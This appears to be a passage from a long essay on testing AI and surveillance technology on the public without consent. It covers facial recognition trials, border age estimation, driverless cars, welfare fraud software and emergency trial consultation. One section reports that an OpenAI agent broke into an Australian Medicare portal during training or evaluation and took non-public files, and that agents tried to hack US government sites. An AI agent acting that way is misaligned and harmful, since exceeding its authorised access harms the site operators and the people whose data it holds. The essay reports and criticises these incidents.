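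Other passengers were supposed to be able to avoid the trial. Blue signs and stickers marked the test area, and white stickers marked a route around it. Critics still called this a trial "in hiding", since people might not notice or understand the stickers. But the police were not looking for these passengers, and a false match would not have led officers to question them about a crime.

The Federal Police evaluated the Berlin trial themselves and found the technology promising, although the interior ministry had never defined what would count as efficient. In January 2020 the ministry still decided not to install it at stations and airports for the time being, and to buy additional ordinary security cameras. Berlin is unusual among these trials because the authorities did not move straight to wider use.

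Nice tested live facial recognition over three days of its carnival in February 2019, with six cameras at one entrance. There was no clear basis in French law for a large trial on the public, so the city relied on consent. Visitors could read about the test on signs and choose whether to use that entrance. The city submitted a risk assessment to France's data protection authority and met its staff beforehand.

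Only eight volunteers supplied pictures to test identity checks, including one person in disguise and another whose photograph was 40 years old. The city's own report declared the trial a success, but eight people are far too few to show that. If each walked past once, software that missed one person in ten would still have a 43% chance of recognising all eight. The software company had also lent its product for free, and the mayor was already keen on using it. Asking for consent made the test fairer to the volunteers but did not make the results more reliable.

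### The case for using the cameras

During the London trials, officers stopped more people whom the system had misidentified than people it had identified correctly. The Metropolitan Police can point to much better results since then. According to its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025), its use of the cameras led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, and more than a quarter of those arrested were involved in violence against women and girls. Only ten people triggered false alerts in that time. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of them, spoke to the others for less than five minutes each, and arrested none.

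Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) reports the argument of Sir Mark Rowley, the force's commissioner, that policing will fail unless it can keep up with criminals' use of technology. The force says that for people who do not match, the encounter is fleeting and the system deletes their data at once. These arguments are serious, because catching a wanted rapist whom officers would otherwise have missed is a real gain to weigh against a momentary scan of everyone else. But arrest totals cannot show how many wanted people officers would have caught anyway, or how many walked past unrecognised.

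Eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, and interpreting the figure requires knowing the racial makeup of the crowd that passed the cameras. Still, together with the NPL's findings at lower thresholds, the figure is a reason to test the software carefully on black faces.

### Thompson and Carlo

In February 2024, cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a black volunteer who works with young people affected by violence, to a picture of his brother. Police questioned him for more than 20 minutes, although he showed them several identity documents, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight*.

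Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, took the force to court. After they began the case, the force reviewed its policy and in September 2024 removed some broad categories from its watchlists, such as victims and associates of other people on the list. The challenge therefore concerned the new policy, which the High Court upheld on 21 April 2026 (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026).

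The policy allows the cameras in three situations: at crime hotspots or places where missing people are likely to be, to protect major events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will appear. A senior officer must authorise each use after an assessment of whether it is proportionate. The claimants argued that hotspots could cover most of London and that officers could still choose almost any busy place. The judges found that the rules restricted officers' choices clearly enough, and that the faults the Court of Appeal had found in South Wales did not arise.

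The claimants had kept their case narrow. They accepted that the police could lawfully use facial recognition in principle, and did not argue that the policy was disproportionate or that the force had neglected its equality duty. Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that this left significant questions unanswered. The judges stressed that they were not ruling on the technology's merits as a policing tool. A useless trial could pass the same legal test if the force followed clear rules, but it would fail the entry conditions for emergency research.

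Thompson responded by seeking to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the case.

### What the Croydon figures can show

The Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. Officers fixed cameras to lampposts and similar supports and monitored them remotely, while colleagues on the street stood ready to make stops. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests, or roughly one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force also announced that crime in the area had fallen by 10.5% from the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls by 21%.

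Comparing the same months in two years removes the effect of the seasons, but little else. Crime might have been falling across London, other police work in Croydon might have changed, or offenders might have moved a few streets away. Also, if the police choose a place because crime there has recently been unusually high, it will probably fall somewhat even if they do nothing, which statisticians call regression to the mean.

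A control area would deal with part of this. Suppose crime had fallen by 8% over the same months in a similar town centre without the cameras. The best estimate of their effect would then be about 2.5 percentage points, and chance might well account for all of it. If crime had risen by 5% in the other town, the estimated effect in Croydon would be larger than the force's own figure. The police would also have to count crime in the surrounding streets to see whether it had moved there.

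The published arrest rate is another reason for caution. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests represent about 100 hours of operation in six months. For the cameras to explain most of the fall in crime, the arrests must have removed some very active offenders, or people must have stayed away even when the cameras were off because they could not easily tell whether they were running. Either is possible, but the figures are also consistent with a general decline in crime.

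Random assignment would have provided much better evidence. A police force could randomise suitable town centres, as PAMPer's researchers did with air bases, or switch the cameras on in randomly chosen weeks, and compare arrests and reported crime. Giving officers the same number of hours in the other weeks to look for wanted people by ordinary means would help to show how many of the arrests depended on the software. The public would then at least know what they were getting in return for being scanned, although this would not settle whether the scanning was acceptable.

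According to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026), the force did not wait for such evidence: in June 2026 it planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year, and by October it had chosen December for Oxford Street. British Transport Police also extended its trial to the Underground, even though the cameras had not produced one correct alert by June, according to Big Brother Watch.

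### Handheld scans

The Metropolitan Police has also been trying out a handheld version, in which an officer points a device at someone's face to identify them. The public learned of it on 26 February 2026, when London's mayor confirmed a six-month pilot with about 100 devices under questioning from Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that the force said on its website at the time that it did not use the technology. By 20 November, 100 officers were trying it on the streets.

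The officer can easily ask the one person standing in front of the device for consent, so the size of the crowd is no excuse for not asking here. There may be good reasons to scan someone who refuses, such as when a suspect appears to have given a false name, but those reasons concern police powers, not whether asking is feasible. People in England and Wales generally do not have to answer an officer's questions unless there are reasonable grounds to suspect them of a crime, but a scan could identify them even if they refuse to answer.

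Officers using handheld devices also choose whom to scan, so they can treat groups unequally even if the software is perfectly accurate. Big Brother Watch (2026) found that black and Asian people accounted for almost a quarter of these scans in South Wales, though they make up 7% of the population. Some of the gap might reflect where officers patrol or whom they have grounds to question. A proper trial would record the reason for each scan and whether the person agreed, so that evaluators could check this. Big Brother Watch accuses the police of using the public as "guinea pigs" and wants new deployments to stop until Parliament passes a law.

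### The government's proposals

The government now intends to legislate. On 4 November 2026, after a consultation and research into public attitudes, it proposed a legal framework that would give the police and other public bodies specific powers and duties when they use facial recognition and similar technologies. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), a new independent body would take over the work of the existing regulators, check compliance and enforce standards. The government also wants the framework to help the police adopt new technologies. Big Brother Watch complains that ministers have committed to a fivefold increase in facial recognition at the same time.

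William Webster, the current commissioner for biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plans on 17 November, including the new body's proposed powers to enforce compliance and the statutory code of practice that would accompany the law. At recent deployments he had seen differences in how forces worked, which common standards might correct.

But much of the detail is missing. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, asks what Parliament will put in the law and what it will leave to the code, how anyone will judge whether a use is necessary and proportionate, and whether the new body will have enough money and expertise. He also asks who will decide whether a particular application works and is acceptable. So far, British police forces have judged their own trials and decided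 whether to continue.

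## AI tests at borders, on roads and in public services

Border agencies have more power over the people they test than railway police have over commuters. A commuter who dislikes a camera at a station can often find another way home, but a person asking to enter a country has good reason not to refuse anything the officer deciding their entry asks for. Tests on public roads and in welfare offices raise a similar problem, because people have to cross the street and may need benefits to pay the rent.

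### A lie detector for travellers

Between 2016 and 2019 the European Union paid for iBorderCtrl, a research project whose aims included detecting lies automatically. Travellers would register before their trip and answer questions from an animated border guard, while software judged from their faces whether they were lying. According to *i-BORDER Ctrl*, a description by the Greek security research centre KEMEA, this would require the traveller's consent. The platform then combined the result with other data to assess the risk each traveller posed. Travellers the algorithm classed as harmless could pass quickly through automatic gates, according to *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021).

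The project piloted the system in three countries with Hungarian, Latvian and Greek border officers, who also evaluated it. The pilots used volunteers in controlled scenarios, so nobody risked being refused entry to a country for declining to take part. In its report on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the consortium wrote that the work had "validated the basic concept" and that some results were promising.

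Volunteers are good subjects for testing facial recognition, because the testers know whose face is whose, but they are much less useful for testing a lie detector. A volunteer who lies on a researcher's instructions faces no consequences if caught, while a real traveller may be terrified and telling the truth. An early laboratory test used about 30 people acting out roles, and the software was right roughly three times in four. That accuracy would be far too low for a border even if the acting had been realistic. If 100 of every 10,000 travellers lied, the software would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag 2,475 honest people.

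Outsiders had trouble checking the project. Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the EU's research agency for its documents and sued when the agency withheld many of them. According to AI Regulation, a website on AI law, the EU's General Court found that the agency had never decided on his request for the papers about the project's authorisation and should have released all of one report and more of several others. EDRi's *European court supports transparency in risky EU border tech experiments* emphasised that the court also accepted that the public has an interest in democratic oversight of surveillance technology while it is being developed.

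But the court let the agency withhold material that touched on the companies' commercial interests. Breyer appealed, arguing that the public interest should prevail and that such projects should be open from the start. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the earlier judgment on 7 September 2023 (DeBandt, *Breyer Case*). An emergency medicine trial in the United States could not have begun on these terms, because its plans and risks must be made public first.

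The lie detector never came into regular use at EU borders, but the Commission gave €8 million to a follow-up project. AlgorithmWatch's *iBorderCtrl* quotes documents from two later border projects, TRESSPASS and FLEXI-cross, which both planned to build on the lie detector project's results or experience.

### Estimating the age of asylum seekers

Many young people reach Britain without documents, often in small boats. Immigration officers who doubt that someone is a child may treat that person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" they are significantly over 18. Anyone else whose age is in doubt goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers may then carry out a longer assessment. The UK Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026) explains why the department wants to give officers software that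 estimates age from a photograph.

*Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) reports that a child classed as an adult in the officers' first decision goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview. The child cannot appeal and can only seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful.

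The plan is running late. In July 2025 the responsible minister told the UK Parliament that the software could be part of the age assessment system during 2026. Under the tender, testing and analysis were expected to start on 2 February 2026, but evaluating the products took longer than planned, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026). On 28 May the Home Office awarded a three-year contract worth £322,000 to Akhter Computers and the German company Cognitec. EIN's *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI* reports that a trial on live cases should follow at a processing centre in Dover in 2027, and that no test result had yet influenced a decision. Testing was still under way in late 2026.

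So far, the people exposed are those in the test photographs. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on a test of seven algorithms with 2.5 million images. Most were visa and residence permit photographs, and a smaller number showed asylum seekers. About 500 people had also been photographed when they first met officials, which is when disputes over age usually arise.

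People who hand over a photograph to get a visa have not obviously agreed to its use in developing a tool for asylum cases, even though a test on stored photographs harms nobody directly. In an open letter in Human Rights Watch's *UK* (2026), 63 organisations asked the Home Office what consent covered any data from asylum seekers. They also asked for the test results and the assessments of the project's effects on equality and data protection. In October, Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026) was still urging the public to demand the assessments from the Home Secretary.

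In the leaked results, even the best product tended to overestimate the age of minors, and on average it judged a 17-year-old to be over 18. Its average error for males from sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls from the region, the average error was 4.6 years, enough for it to judge a 14-year-old to be an adult. Sub-Saharan Africans were the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

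It is unclear whether Cognitec's product was the best, so Lighthouse Reports analysed the company's results in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The software estimated that more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds were 18 or over when it used webcam photographs taken by border officers, and more than a third when it used better photographs from an immigration office.

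These figures overstate the danger if the Home Office sets a higher threshold, as its guide suggests it could. Shops often ask for proof of age from anyone who looks under 25, and the software could likewise class people as adults only if it estimates that they are well over 18. This would protect more children but misclassify more adults as children. It would also widen the relative gap between groups. If a higher threshold reduced the share of 16-year-olds wrongly classed as adults from 50% to 10% in one group and from 20% to 1% in another, both groups would be safer, but the first group's risk would rise from two and a half times the second's to ten times. Lighthouse Reports found a similar pattern in Cognitec's results. At a threshold of 18, West African 16-year-olds were more than twice as likely to be misclassified as Eastern Europeans of the same age, and at a threshold of 24 they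 were more than ten times as likely.

### The case for testing at the border

The Home Office has a reasonable case for looking for a better way to assess age. Officers make these decisions quickly and under pressure, and they often get them wrong. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, 17% of the people officers initially judged to be adults between July and December 2025 later turned out to be children. That figure leaves out any child who never got a second assessment. The chief inspector of borders found a much higher proportion in an earlier sample, 22 out of 29, but counted only people whose cases local authorities had gone on to decide, which were probably the more doubtful ones.

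It also matters when officials mistake an adult for a child, because the adult may end up living or studying with children. A photograph is also quicker and less intrusive than the X-rays and scans the government had considered. The UK Home Office stresses that officers will still make the decision and will use the software only to test their own judgement.

A trial would have to measure how much the software's estimates sway officers. An officer who has begun to doubt a boy's age may become more certain when the software estimates that he is 21. In the London facial recognition trials, officers often overruled colleagues who had advised against a stop. The Dover trial could guard against this by starting as a silent test, in which officers record their decisions without seeing the estimates and researchers compare the two afterwards. The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory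 to review its testing and trial reports independently, which is more outside checking than most police trials had. The review would be more useful if the laboratory could also halt the trial.

It is also unclear what the estimates should be compared with. NIST can check its photographs against recorded dates of birth, but asylum seekers whose age is disputed usually have no reliable record. A trial would have to rely on social workers' later age assessments. The Age Estimation Science Advisory Committee's *Biological evaluation methods to assist in assessing the age* (2023), a report by the Home Office's own advisers, notes that nobody had tested the accuracy or consistency of those assessments. The software's estimates could therefore match the social workers' and still be wrong.

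An asylum trial could offer the prospect of direct benefit that the emergency medicine rule requires, depending on how officials use the result. If officers could use an age estimate only as a reason not to treat someone as an adult, the scan would leave no child worse off and some better off. But Alex Norris, the minister for border security and asylum, has presented the technology chiefly as a way to catch adults who pose as children. In a trial with that purpose, children would bear a risk for the benefit of the asylum system.

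### Asking someone who cannot safely refuse

A young person at Dover has time to hear an explanation and could say no, but the officer asking for consent also helps decide where they will sleep and possibly whether they will be detained. Even if the officer promises that a refusal will not count against them, someone who has just arrived from a country where officials lie has little reason to believe it. The Home Office's guide notes that websites and some shops already use age estimation, but a website asks permission to use the camera, and an adult customer can usually instead show identification, which these asylum seekers lack.

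The person's capacity to consent is also in dispute. An adult can normally consent alone, but a child usually needs a parent or guardian to agree as well. Officials cannot tell which rule applies without knowing the person's age, and an unaccompanied child has no parent present. The safest course would be to treat anyone whose age is in doubt as a child when seeking consent, and to give them an adult adviser who does not work for the Home Office.

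The government's advisers were stricter about X-rays and scans of teeth and bones. They wanted young people to receive clear information and give informed consent, and said that refusing should not automatically lead to assumptions or consequences. They knew of many reasons for refusing that had nothing to do with hiding one's age. They also wanted existing medical images to be reused only with freely given consent. Some difference in treatment is justified because X-rays, unlike photographs, involve radiation. But the young person is under the same pressure in both cases, and a wrong result from a photograph is just as harmful.

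Petra Molnar, a lawyer and anthropologist, argues that governments test risky technology on migrants. In her view, border agencies can do this because they have wide discretion, work largely out of sight, and deal with people who have few rights and little chance of suing. Once the technology is normal at the border, it can spread to everyone else.

The history of age estimation only partly supports Molnar's argument, because migrants are not always the first to be tested. Companies developed the software for age-restricted goods and websites, and it reached the border later. London police likewise tested facial recognition on shoppers and carnival crowds. Molnar's argument is stronger as a claim about consequences. An adult whom a website mistakes for a teenager can show a driving licence, but a 16-year-old whom an officer mistakes for an adult may be locked up with strangers and have to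 find a lawyer to get out.

### Cameras at the Olympics

France passed a law in May 2023 before it tested algorithmic video surveillance around the 2024 Olympics. The law let police and transport operators run software on camera footage of large events until March 2025. The software looked for a fixed set of situations, such as abandoned objects, dangerous crowd movements and people entering closed areas. The law ruled out facial recognition, so the software did not try to identify anyone. Spectators and passengers could read notices about the cameras, but could hardly avoid being filmed without missing the event or the train.

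The law also required an evaluation, and a committee led by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux found that the software's performance varied greatly by task. It did fairly well at spotting people in closed areas or moving in the wrong direction, but much worse at recognising abandoned objects. Because the law had fixed the tasks in advance, the committee could identify which ones the software did badly. The South Wales trials of facial recognition had no such fixed aims, so their evaluators had much less to measure the results against.

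### Driverless cars on public roads

Passengers in an experimental car have usually chosen to ride in it, and the company could ask each of them to sign a consent form, but it could not ask every pedestrian the car might pass. Mollen (2025) argues in *Prototype Ethics* that tests in everyday settings turn people into research subjects merely because they live in a place or pass through it. He concludes that informed consent and the right to withdraw often cannot be upheld without severely altering such research.

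An Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software did not correctly identify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to intervene, had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal accident investigators blamed the driver's inattention and criticised Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

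The second accident happened in San Francisco in October 2023. A hit-and-run driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her 20 feet, as Yeung and Li recount. California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits and accused it of withholding information about the accident. Cruise halted its driverless operations nationwide.

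According to Yeung and Li, many places now have special rules for testing driverless vehicles on the road, but there are no general rules for other AI tests. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, so a company needs the regulator's approval before it removes the driver, and the regulator can withdraw that approval. British police forces faced no comparable requirement when they began testing facial recognition. Even with permits, pedestrians have no choice about being part of the tests. In August 2023, after a collision with a fire engine, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had Cruise halve its driverless fleet in San Francisco, but it suspended the permits only after the accident in October. Between accidents, the department has to judge a company's safety largely by what the company reports.

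### Amsterdam's search for welfare fraud

Amsterdam tried harder than most public bodies to make its AI fair. Its Smart Check software was meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for mistakes or fraud. The city trained it on earlier investigations, and an early version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Developers reduced the gap by adjusting the weight given to different cases in the training data. In 2023 the city tested the new version on real applications.

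During this pilot the bias came back in a different form, and the software now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the city's caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate. A laboratory test had suggested that the bias problem was solved, so the city could not easily have learned this without the pilot. But it did so by testing the software on people who needed money for food and rent and could hardly withdraw their applications to avoid it.

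The Participation Council, which represents benefit recipients in Amsterdam, had opposed the project. Its members objected to treating applicants as potential fraudsters and doubted that the software was needed. The developers could answer complaints about bias by changing the model, but no change could meet these objections. After the disappointing results, the city stopped the project instead of trying to correct the software again, which is rare for a public body testing an AI system.

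### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

In all these cases, someone had at least decided whom or where to test. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, and this one was researching medical spending. It had first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then obtained both public and non-public files from the Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

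The breach almost certainly happened while OpenAI was training or evaluating the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described the review as covering the agents' use of the internet "during training and evaluation". Neither statement establishes whether the breach happened during training or during evaluation, though the distinction would have made little difference to the Australians who ran the portal.

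OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, but the company did not notify Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, until 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message a day later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public disclosure on 24 September. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long".

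The harm appears to have been limited. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, or deleted any data. The government still set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for an AI safety law in 2027.

Consent could not have protected anyone, because OpenAI did not know beforehand that its agent would go to the Medicare portal. For the same reason, a review board could not have consulted the Australian public about the test. But it could have asked why an agent without the usual safeguards had access to the open internet, whether anyone was watching it, and how soon the company would notice if it broke into something. Emergency researchers also enrol strangers, but they know in advance which hospitals and ambulances will take part, and they know at once when they have enrolled somebody.

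OpenAI's own review did not find every incident. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found agents misusing other federal and state government sites, and could not clearly trace some of these agents to any company.

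## Community consultation

Researchers at Hennepin County Medical Center had given ketamine to agitated people without using the emergency exception. The hospital later joined a ketamine trial that did use it, the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice for Intubation (RSI). The trial compared ketamine with etomidate, another common sedative, in critically ill adults who urgently needed a breathing tube. Six US hospitals enrolled 2,365 patients between April 2022 and August 2025. Before a hospital enrolled its first patient, the researchers had to explain the plan to local people, including that nobody would ask patients for consent first, and hear their views.

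### A discussion, not a vote

Community consultation is a two-way discussion with representatives of the people a trial will affect. Under the FDA's guide, investigators should describe the trial's risks and expected benefits, explain why they cannot ask patients for consent, and respond to what people say. This must happen before the review board makes its final decision on the trial, because the board is supposed to take the public's concerns into account.

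The rule names two communities. The first is the place where the trial will run, usually the city or region around the hospital, including its ambulance crews and emergency staff. The second is the group from which the patients will come, people whose medical condition or other characteristic makes them more likely to end up in the trial. This would include the parents of children with neurological impairments for a trial on childhood seizures, and teenage boys for a trial on car crash injuries. A town hall meeting could draw many local people without reaching anyone in this second group. The FDA suggests looking up the last 50 to 100 patients admitted with the condition and noting their age, sex and ethnicity.

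The community does not vote on a trial, and the rule sets no minimum level of approval. The FDA rejects the idea of "community consent", in which leaders would agree to a trial on behalf of everyone else. The board can approve a trial that some people oppose, but its minutes must record the opposition and the board's reasons for going ahead. It can also ask for changes, exclude a group that objects (if researchers can recognise its members), or refuse to let the trial run in that community. If nobody attends a meeting, the board should not take that as agreement. The FDA encourages board members to attend the meetings, since otherwise they depend on a summary by investigators who want the trial to go ahead.

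Unlike consultation, public disclosure is one-way. An advertisement is only disclosure, however many people see it, because it does not give them a say. Opinion polls fall between the two. They can show how many people object, but respondents usually cannot question the researchers or raise a problem that the questionnaire leaves out. The FDA accepts surveys as one of several consultation methods, and most investigators have relied on them at least in part.

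### Consultation in the RSI trial

*Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the six hospitals consulted and informed their communities. The researchers began with two small-group sessions, one with clinicians and one with patients and community members. People who had experienced emergency intubation advised them to use social media rather than television and radio, and to work through local clinics and support groups. The coordinating centre at Vanderbilt University then gave each hospital a template of compulsory and optional activities.

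Staff surveyed 789 patients and relatives in the waiting rooms of emergency departments and intensive care units. About 96% agreed that the trial was important, and 92% either agreed with doing it without consent or were indifferent. If the patients in the trial had held the same views, the remaining 8%, or about 190 people, would have objected to being enrolled without consent.

The hospitals also invited more than 200 local groups, including churches and support groups for people with lung disease, to meetings. Nine small-group sessions drew 82 people with experience of critical illness. In this format, researchers pay 8 to 12 participants to spend two hours advising them on a particular part of the study. Nine town halls, which allowed wider discussion, drew 156 people (about 17 each).

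The participants mostly supported the trial, but they wanted researchers to tell patients promptly that they had been enrolled. At a session for Black participants, people asked the researchers to make a deliberate effort to build trust because of past abuses in medical research. One participant in the consultation said that "the trust line is broken with minority communities".

The researchers revised the documents for patients, changed how they described the trial, and changed how they trained staff to approach patients and families. Lewis and colleagues report no change to the comparison of the two drugs or to who could be enrolled. They acknowledge that they did not track changes as they made them, so they cannot say how many came from the public and how many from review boards or other doctors.

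Patients had more formal power on the trial's steering committee, where six patient investigators, including survivors of critical illness, had full voting rights. The emergency rule does not require this.

Public disclosure reached far more people than the meetings. Advertisements on Facebook and Instagram cost $8,291 in total and received about 1.2 million views, though a view does not necessarily mean someone read the advertisement. Across the five hospitals that reported clicks, only about 1.4% of views led to a click, and three-quarters of the clicks came from a single hospital's campaign.

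Consultation and disclosure together took an average of 139 staff hours and cost about $18,822 per hospital, or roughly $48 for each patient in the trial. Staff estimated their hours afterwards from memory, and the figures leave out the coordinating centre's considerable work. Even so, the reported costs were lower than in earlier trials, which had reported totals of $50,000 to $60,000 per site and up to three years of work. The RSI trial could reasonably involve less consultation than a trial of a new drug, because doctors had been using both sedatives for decades.

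### How the question changes the answer

Feldman, Hey and colleagues (2019), in *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials*, reviewed nearly 16,000 pages that researchers had submitted to the FDA since 1996. Of 41 trials, 27 included surveys, with 42,448 respondents in total. The PAMPer plasma trial was among the other 14. Its researchers may still have consulted people, because the FDA asks researchers to file evidence only of public disclosure.

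The surveys asked four kinds of question, and approval depended heavily on which one people answered.

| What people were asked to accept | Answers | Approved | Rejected | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exception in principle | 16,995 | 58.4% | 24.8% | 16.8% |
| Enrolment of a relative | 6,428 | 68.6% | 21.4% | 10.0% |
| Their own enrolment | 34,671 | 73.0% | 15.7% | 11.4% |
| A trial in their community | 14,267 | 86.5% | 7.7% | 5.9% |

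Some of this spread may be because the trials surveyed different people, but the wording of the questions clearly matters too. Some surveys asked people whether they would "want to be enrolled", and others whether they would "be okay with being included", which is much easier to accept. Researchers on the same trial sometimes worded a question differently at different hospitals.

A trial of treatments for prolonged seizures provides clearer evidence, because its researchers asked the same people two questions. *Exploring the inclusion of under-served groups in trials methodology research* (Raven-Gregg and Shepherd, 2021) reports that black and white participants were equally glad that they or their relatives had been in the trial. But when asked whether it was acceptable to enrol people without permission, more black than white participants said no. People can be glad they were in a trial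 and still think someone should have asked them first. The first question alone would not have revealed this disagreement.

Researchers can also make support look stronger by how they group answers. The RSI figure of 92% includes people who were indifferent, whom Feldman and colleagues would have counted separately. *Protocol for a parallel-group, superiority randomized controlled trial of the PulsePoint mobile* describes a trial of a phone app meant to get more bystanders to help people in cardiac arrest. It reports that 95% of 187 online survey respondents felt anywhere from "very comfortable" to "neutral" about the research. A review board reading either figure could easily mistake a lack of objection for support.

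*Alternative models of consent in out-of-hospital transfusion trials* reports a newer Canadian survey that gave people a middle option. Researchers surveyed 1,000 adults, weighted to match the national census, to help design a trial of blood transfusion before patients reach hospital. Forty per cent accepted alternatives to ordinary consent without conditions, 36% said it would depend on factors such as the severity of the injury and the risk, and 23% were opposed. The researchers could have reported 76% support by counting everyone who was not opposed, or 40% by counting only unconditional support. Discussion would be most useful with the 36% in between, because they have told the researchers what their answer depends on.

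Feldman and colleagues want researchers to use a standard, properly tested questionnaire so that review boards can compare trials and notice when one has unusually little support. This would help if the questionnaire includes more than one kind of question. A board that asks only about a trial "in your community" will tend to get the most favourable answer, partly because respondents may not imagine themselves as the patient.

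### Who gets asked

African Americans made up 29.3% of people of known race enrolled at US sites, but only about 17% of those surveyed in the US. They were 13.4% of the US population in 2018, so their share of those surveyed was closer to their share of the population than to their share of the patients. Men made up nearly two-thirds of those enrolled and 43% of those surveyed.

The high share of black patients could have arisen without researchers singling them out. Most of the trials concerned cardiac arrest, severe bleeding or brain injury, which may affect black people more often in the areas around the hospitals. Whatever the reason, the people consulted should be compared with the patients enrolled, because the FDA tells investigators to consult those most likely to be enrolled. Checking the records of earlier patients, as the agency suggests, would have shown most research teams whom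 they needed to reach.

The groups that the surveys missed also seem to be more sceptical. When the share of black respondents in a survey group was ten percentage points higher, the odds of approving the exception in principle were about 30% lower, and the odds of accepting a relative's enrolment were 18% lower. The difference for people's own enrolment was smaller and could have been due to chance. Feldman and colleagues had data mainly on groups, so they could not tell how individual black respondents answered.

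Researchers could correct the percentages by giving more weight to black respondents, but the totals would change little. Suppose that half of black respondents and three-quarters of everyone else approve of a trial. Overall approval would be 71% in a survey where 17% of respondents are black, and 68% in one where 29% are. A review board would probably make the same decision either way. The bigger problem is that researchers hear less about why people object and what might be done about it, and weighting cannot fix that.

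Raven-Gregg and Shepherd add that many studies of attitudes to research without prior consent either omit ethnicity or combine very different ethnic groups. One American survey grouped 110 African Americans with much smaller numbers of Asian, Hispanic and Native American respondents as "non-white". In another study, white people were more accepting of enrolment without consent if someone close to them had suffered a brain injury, but black people were not. Researchers who assume that experience of an emergency makes everyone more favourable to such research may therefore be generalising from their white respondents.

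### Is consultation a ritual?

Critics suspect that researchers consult the public because they have to and then do what they had already planned. Interviews with eleven review board members who had experience of emergency trials give some evidence for this, though so few people cannot represent every board. The members said they mostly relied on summaries of the consultations. None used specific criteria to judge them, and none could recall a consultation that had led a board to change or refuse a trial.

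The KEEP PACE trial at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota compared etomidate with a mixture of ketamine and propofol. *Community Consultation for Planned Emergent Use Research* (Smischney, Pannu and colleagues, 2018) describes four focus groups with 27 participants. Without prompting, participants said that patients who later declined to take part should be able to have their data removed. The review board had also been pressing for something like this because it was uneasy about enrolling people without consent. The researchers added the option to the trial's design.

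But the change conflicted with the FDA's rule against withdrawing data already collected. If the families of patients who died were more likely to withdraw, the treatment would look safer than it was. After several meetings, the researchers settled on a narrower version that let patients keep later data out of the study but retained anything collected before the conversation. The participants therefore lost most of what they had gained by changing the trial. Most respondents in the Canadian survey, however, said researchers should be able to keep data collected before a withdrawal, so another consultation might not have raised the problem.

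The Mayo researchers also found that the answers depended on whom they invited. Three of the four groups were people affiliated with the clinic, such as employees and their spouses. The fourth, which met at another local health provider, was noticeably more sceptical of research. Nobody came to the trial's first public meeting. In an earlier American survey reviewed in *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, 49% of respondents said they would attend such a meeting, but only 5% knew of any research in their community using the exception. Moving the discussion online does not necessarily help. *Design and implementation of community consultation for research* describes two emergency intubation trials that did so and had less active engagement.

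In *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials*, Largent, Joffe and colleagues (2024) argue that community consultation should become the default in many non-emergency trials that waive consent. They say that discussing a study with people like its future participants shows respect for them even if the study doesn't change, and that researchers who expect to defend a study in public are less likely to propose one they could not defend. They accept that some researchers will consult only for show, and that this could make a trial look more acceptable than it is.

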